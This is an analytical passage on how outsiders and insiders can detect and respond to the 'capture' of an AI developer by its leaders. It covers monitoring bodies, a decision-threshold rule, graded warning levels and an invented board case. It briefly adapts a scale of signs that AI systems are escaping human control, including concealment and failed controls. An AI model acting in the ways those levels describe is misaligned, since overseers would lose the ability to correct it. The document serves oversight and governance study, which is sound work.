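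Most of the index measures safety practice, but one of its six areas, governance and accountability, is relevant to capture. It covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The July 2025 edition found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Better safety tests could offset a weaker board in the overall grade, so an observer should compare the governance indicators one at a time. The grades also come out only twice a year, so if a board lost a power in August, readers might not find out until December.

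The Midas Project, a small US non-profit, runs trackers that it can update at any time. One scores companies on the safety promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and another logs changes to their policies, including unannounced ones. In May 2025 the group pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing a safety framework. An observer of capture needs dated events like this, although most of those in the trackers concern safety practice.

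Another Midas Project publication, *The OpenAI Files* (2025), is much closer to the subject of capture. The group worked with the Tech Oversight Project to collect evidence about the conduct of OpenAI's leaders, their conflicts of interest and the company's restructuring. But the collection is the work of critics and covers only OpenAI. Nobody has made a similar one for each of OpenAI's rivals, so readers can't tell how unusual the events in it are.

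Trackers can become more powerful when the law requires a company to keep its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The same approach could work for a promise about who controls access to model weights, if the company's framework included it.

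None of these projects regularly reports how long safety positions stay vacant, how the oversight teams' share of computing power changes, or when testers' agreements end. Volunteers could track the vacancies and the end dates of the agreements from public information.

### Monitors with interests of their own

Some monitors depend on, or compete with, the companies they watch. OpenAI pays to license articles from the *Financial Times* and from News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*. Both newspapers have published damaging reports about OpenAI despite these payments. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and received early funding from Musk. Its grades may still be right, but readers have reason to check the evidence behind harsh ones.

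Outside critics can face pressure as well. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees. OpenAI said it was trying to find out who was funding and coordinating its critics. Companies in litigation may demand relevant evidence, and Musk's involvement made it reasonable to ask about funding. But a former employee might hesitate to talk to a group whose records OpenAI could obtain.

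A developer can also use secrecy to keep monitors out. Both state laws allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. For secret government work, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting officials classify the content of a decision record but never its existence. An observer would then know that someone had made a decision and could ask a legislator with clearance to read the record.

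Governments are the hardest monitors to assess because they may want control of the technology themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they also rely on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might give the state information about their internal models in return for energy and better security. Such a deal would let officials see inside the company, but it would also give them a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders.

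The FTC's demands could be either ordinary law enforcement or political pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) described an unresolved dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic later warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The demand for testimony also arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. But OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, the FTC said that more organisations would follow, and the incidents it asked about happened. The demands would look more like pressure if the FTC dropped its questions as soon as Anthropic gave the Pentagon what it wanted.

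California's law does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A chief executive with a friendly federal agency as a customer might therefore be able to use a contract to escape some of the law's duties. The federal government could also remove the state laws altogether. According to DWT, President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

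It helps to have several monitors that answer to different people. An official in Washington might ignore the capture of a developer that was useful to the government, but could not order New York's regulator, the European Commission or a newspaper to ignore it too.

### Which monitor for which sign

For each sign, the table lists the outsider best placed to see it or, if no outsider can, the insider who would have to report it.

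| Sign | Best-placed monitor | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A safety leader leaves and the post stays empty for three months | Journalists and trackers | No law requires an announcement |
| Leaders force out directors who opposed them | Readers of securities filings, or journalists if the company is private | Stated reasons are often untrue |
| An oversight team loses staff, budget or computing power relative to the company | The EU AI Office | The code sets no minimum |
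| The board gets less information, or gets it later | Directors, then shareholders who inspect board papers | Shareholders usually need grounds for suspicion first |
| The company amends its charter or a policy to weaken a check | Researchers who compare versions, using registries and filings | Private companies need not file bylaws or voting agreements |
| Outside testers get less time or access, or lose the right to publish | The testers | Their contracts may forbid them to say so |
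| The gap between internal and public models widens | Testers with access to internal models | They may be unable to publish the results |
| A model stays private after the stated reason lapses | Journalists and researchers who recorded the reason | The company decides when the reason has lapsed |
| Leaders can use an unrestricted model that the board and auditors cannot | Staff who manage access to models | The law may not protect their report |
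| Named leaders gain an exemption from logging | Staff who run the monitoring | The law may not protect their report |
| One person acquires powers that the rules had kept apart | Security staff | The same person may be able to hide the change |
| A regular attestation stops or its wording weakens | Anyone who records the due dates | Few developers publish attestations |
| Leaders openly defy a check | Journalists and courts | It comes too late |

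No outsider has the job of watching for private access to unrestricted models, exemptions from logging or the accumulation of permissions, which are among the signs most specific to capture. Nobody outside regularly checks what information directors receive either, though a loss of that information may be the earliest sign.

New York could fill part of this gap without passing another law. The new office could use its rule-making power to require each developer to state, in its quarterly summary, how many people can use an unrestricted internal model without logging and whether any of them is an executive. The act already covers risks from internal use, so the office could justify the question if developers objected that it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Answering it would take one line. The individual summaries would stay confidential, but from 2028 the office could include a combined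 figure in its yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders.

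## Deciding when to act on a warning

Anyone who notices a sign of capture has to decide what to do about it, usually with incomplete evidence. The decision is easier to make in advance. Directors should find it easier to agree on a response to a missing attestation before one is missing, because they can treat it as a question about procedure instead of arguing about a particular chief executive who may be at the meeting.

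Military warning analysts prepare in advance by writing what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call "scripted contingency response actions". Research on financial crises also favours deciding early. Forecasters often choose the alarm threshold that would have worked best on past crises. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (2019) found that such thresholds shift as new data arrive, and that thresholds chosen beforehand, purely from how much policymakers mind false alarms compared with missed crises, did as well or better on new data. Observers of AI developers have no past captures to learn from, so they would have to use the second method anyway.

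The planned responses should range from minor to drastic. Directors whose only options are to do nothing or to dismiss the chief executive will probably do nothing for too long. The UK Met Office, for example, grades its weather warnings in four colours, and its advice for the top three is "be aware", "be prepared" and "take action".

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that capture is under way. *C_f* is the cost of acting when it is not, and *C_m* is the cost of failing to act when it is. On average, acting wrongly costs (1 − *p*) × *C_f*, and failing to act costs *p* × *C_m*. Acting is better when the second figure is larger, which happens when

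*p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)*

According to *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024), Pauker and Kassirer proposed this rule almost fifty years ago for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer security alerts, and adds that analysts should investigate a very uncertain alert even if its probability is slightly below the threshold.

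Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the units are arbitrary. The table sets the loss from missing a capture at 50 and uses invented figures for the loss from each response.

| Response | Cost if there is no capture | Justified above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question in writing | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Hold an independent inquiry | 1 | 2% |
| Notify an authority | 5 | 9% |
| Refuse consent to a major decision | 10 | 17% |
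| Try to remove the chief executive | 20 | 29% |

If a developer has a 2 percent chance of capture each year, an inquiry is worth holding every year, even before any sign appears. A routine inquiry can also start without anyone having to accuse anyone else.

Many people will be unable to put a number on the harm capture would do. Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from the probability. At 20 percent, acting is justified only if missing a capture would be at least four times as bad as responding to a false alarm, because (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 is 4. In the earlier examples, a surprise departure raised the chance of capture to 5.9 percent, which requires a ratio of about 16. After a missing attestation, the chance was 34 percent, which requires a ratio of about two. Directors can discuss whether missing a capture is twice as bad or 16 times as bad without agreeing on any units.

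The rule's main weakness is that people can disagree widely about the costs. If shareholders put the cost of a missed capture at 50 and the public puts it at 500, the threshold for trying to remove a chief executive is 29 percent for shareholders and 4 percent for the public. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, found a similar gap in weather forecasting. When they calculated the costs for a typical member of the public, their system issued more high-level rain warnings than the Met Office's tool did. They argue that an agency should be able to state the losses it has assumed and let outsiders examine them, and a developer's board could do the same.

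Someone who assumes a large enough harm from capture can use the rule to justify removing a leader on almost no evidence. But a wrongful removal could also be very dangerous, for example if it put a less careful person in charge of the same models, so the estimates of both harms have to include the worst outcomes.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the rule also assumes no further test is available. A board can usually investigate first, so before taking a drastic step it should compare that step with a short inquiry as well as with doing nothing.

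### Five warning levels

Directors who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on what has happened. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale, based on events, for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It has five levels above a baseline and marks a point beyond which nobody can restore a system to safety without destructive measures. The institute did not say which level the world had reached or list responses for each level.

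The table adapts the scale to capture. The adaptation is this text's own, and nobody has tested it.

| Level | Loss of control of AI systems | Capture of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere | Checks work, and exits and policy changes are at their usual rate |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests | One sign with a plausible ordinary explanation |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same kind | Signs at two checks with no obvious shared cause, or one that the company will not explain |
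| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs in one system | Signs at three or more checks, or one that is rare at sound companies, such as an executive's exemption from logging |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three signs in one case, concealment or measurable harm | Leaders hide a change from the board, punish people for reporting it or disable a check that was about to act |
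| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is widespread | Checks can no longer stop or reverse the leaders' decisions |

Capture has no equivalent of a laboratory test, so the lowest warning level covers weak evidence from the company itself. A developer can reach level 5 without open defiance.

The next table suggests what four kinds of people could do. Each can also use the responses for the lower levels.

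| Level | Director | Employee | Outside tester | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask executives in writing and set a deadline | Note dates and facts | Ask who made the change and why | Ask the company to explain |
| 2 | Demand the original records | Report through the internal channel | Tell the board's safety committee | Compare the change with the company's published promises |
| 3 | Seek an independent inquiry and have someone outside management preserve evidence | Take legal advice and notify an authority | Publish the limits on access | Demand documents |
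| 4 | Refuse consent to further changes and consider removing the leader | Refuse to sign false statements or carry out unlawful orders | Withdraw any assurance that no longer holds | Take testimony and go to court |
| 5 | Ask a court to enforce the board's powers | Refuse to cooperate, together with colleagues | Give authorities all the evidence the law allows | Seek emergency orders or restrict the company's models |

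Employees take the greatest personal risk. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes reports to an employer, to a government body and to the public. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a person whose employer retaliates can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may get compensation or their job back, but only after the harm is done. An employee who raises a false alarm may lose their career, so many will wait for stronger evidence than the public would want them to. With better legal protection, employees would risk less and act on weaker evidence.

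An employee who wants to preserve evidence is safer keeping dated notes of what they saw than copies of confidential files. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. A lawyer can advise on what an employee may lawfully keep.

Reports from staff are worth these precautions. In other industries, whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud and internal audits uncover 16.5 percent, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). The Initiative also describes what happened after six insiders at AI and technology companies spoke out. One lost her job after senior managers moved to suppress her research on AI risks. Her dismissal led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures, a formal inquiry from Congress and changes to Google's AI ethics work. Such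 cases probably achieved more than most, because people seldom write about reports that achieved nothing.

Employees are harder to punish when they act together. Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that AI staff have pushed executives into creating new oversight bodies, and attributes their power to how scarce their skills are. Staff can also use that power against oversight, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

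### Too many alarms

A rule that tolerates false alarms can wear out the people who have to respond to them. Roulston and Smith illustrate this with the fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Sending six villagers to the hillside for an hour costs $60, and a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

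Roulston and Smith then assume that people become less willing to respond as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, where a response costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold rises to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK weather service used for its early warnings. When events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, however, raising the threshold reduces the total cost by less than 5 percent, because forecasts hardly ever reach a high threshold.

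Capture is probably rare, so observers would gain little by staying silent until they were nearly sure. They could instead keep their early responses small and private. A director who writes to the head of security about a late document has not raised a false alarm. Public accusations should be much rarer and should state the estimated probability of capture. Economou and colleagues cite an argument that false alarms need not destroy trust if people understand the basis for them.

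### Acting too soon

Leaders can learn what someone suspects from even a polite question. If capture is under way, they may then restrict access to the records or bring forward a vote. Whoever asks should therefore secure the evidence first, for example by having an outside firm hold a copy of the access logs. A committee that asks for the logs every month also reveals less, because its request in a worrying month looks like all the others.

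An early attempt to remove a leader is riskier still. Gamboa (2024), in *Resistance at the margins*, used 88 interviews and archival research to compare the opponents of two elected presidents who were weakening democracy. At first, both oppositions had some power in state institutions. Álvaro Uribe's opponents in Colombia used it to protect their position and eventually stopped the reform that would have allowed his second re-election. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's opponents tried to force him out by means outside those institutions. They lost their institutional power, which helped him pass more radical reforms.

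The comparison suggests that directors should use their ordinary powers first, by demanding records and refusing consent. But it covers only two countries, and Chávez may have been harder to restrain whatever his opponents did. A vote to dismiss a chief executive is also an ordinary use of a board's powers, unlike a coup. The closer parallel is that directors may lose their seats if the attempt fails. Gamboa adds in *How Oppositions Fight Back* that moderate methods depend on strong support at home and abroad. Directors likewise need to know before they vote whether staff, investors and regulators would accept their decision.

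The leader may also be innocent. If a board removed chief executives whenever the chance of capture was just above 29 percent, about seven in ten of those removed would be innocent. The rule weighs total harm and gives no special weight to fairness to the individual. Investigators can reduce the injustice by examining whether a safeguard still works, without alleging a plot. The leader should see the evidence and have time to answer it, and if the investigators find nothing wrong, they should tell everyone who knew about the inquiry.

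### Acting too late

People can lose the power to act on a warning while they wait, even though waiting feels safe because each new sign is small and more evidence may arrive next month. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who can gain power at his allies' expense while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat works only while they could carry it out, and once he is strong enough, he no longer has to share power.

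Directors have an advantage over a dictator's allies because a court can enforce a company's charter, whereas no independent authority can make a dictator keep a promise to share power (Boix and Svolik 2009). But the charter gives directors little protection if they let the leader rewrite it before they act.

The threshold rule can make the delay worse. Suppose removing a leader would prevent a loss of 50, and an attempt has a 90 percent chance of success. An attempt then prevents a loss of 45 on average, and the threshold for acting is 31 percent. If the leader's allies fill the board and the chance of success drops to 20 percent, an attempt prevents a loss of only 10 on average, and the threshold rises to 67 percent. The directors need more evidence as their position weakens, so they could follow the rule at every meeting and never act.

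Deadlines are the best protection against this. A board could decide in advance that a matter automatically moves up a level if executives have not answered a written question about it within ten days. It could also refuse any change to its own powers until an inquiry is complete. Both measures keep the later options open and have only modest drawbacks.

### An invented case

Calder is an imaginary AI developer. In January, its board adopts the costs in the first table and a starting probability of 2 percent, and makes the chair of its safety committee responsible for following up any signs of capture.

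On 3 March Calder's head of security unexpectedly resigns. The committee thinks such an exit is three times as likely if capture is under way, which raises the probability to 6 percent and the warning to level 1. That justifies an inquiry, but a letter takes less work and might settle the matter, so the chair writes to the chief executive. He replies that the head of security had a better offer, and she confirms it, but neither of them says who now controls access to the model weights.

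A quarterly statement that no one person can open the weights alone is due on 1 April. It is still missing on 1 May, when a 30-day grace period ends. The committee would normally treat this as very strong evidence, but the new head of security may be unprepared, so the committee settles on a likelihood ratio of 4.5. This brings the probability to 22 percent and the warning to level 2.

Meanwhile, the chief executive has asked the board to shorten the safety review for the next model. At 22 percent, the board can justify refusing, and it postpones the vote. It also hires an outside investigator, who copies the access logs before anyone tells the executives about the inquiry.

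By the board's own figures, dismissing the chief executive immediately, as one director wants, would do more harm than good. There is a 78 percent chance that the dismissal would be wrongful, with a harm of 20, so the expected harm is about 15.7. There is a 22 percent chance that it would be justified, with a benefit of 50, so the expected benefit is about 10.8. The expected harm from waiting three weeks for the investigator is only about 0.8, even if there is a 7 percent chance that a capture under way would become irreversible in that time.

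On 22 May the investigator reports that the chief executive gave himself the power to access the model weights alone on 12 March, and used it once. He says that servers had failed while the security post was vacant, and that he forgot to tell the board. The committee considers this finding five times as likely if there is capture than if there isn't, so it raises its probability of capture to 58 percent. The warning is now at level 3, or level 4 if he hid the change deliberately. Calder promised in its published safety framework that two people would approve any such access, so the chair also notifies California's attorney general of a possible breach of state law.

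A probability of 58 percent is twice the threshold for removing him. But that threshold compares removing him with doing nothing, and the board can also take away his access that day. If this would prevent four-fifths of the harm, removing him could prevent only the remaining 10 units, and the threshold for doing so rises to 67 percent. The board orders him to give up his access by evening, under the investigator's supervision, and agrees beforehand to dismiss him if he refuses.

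He complies. The investigator finds that he opened the weights only during the server failure, made no copies and left the monitoring alone. The committee judges this result a tenth as likely under capture as without it, so its estimate of the probability of capture falls to 12 percent. The board decides to keep him. It reprimands him for the missing disclosure, requires the committee's consent before anyone can dismiss the head of security, and has the investigator check the access logs every month for a year.

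The decision depended on the board's starting estimate. A board that began at 10 percent would have reached 60 percent on 1 May, enough to justify trying to remove him before the investigator had seen the logs. A board that began at 0.5 percent would have reached only 6 percent, too low to justify postponing the vote. Either board would have had reason to order the inquiry.
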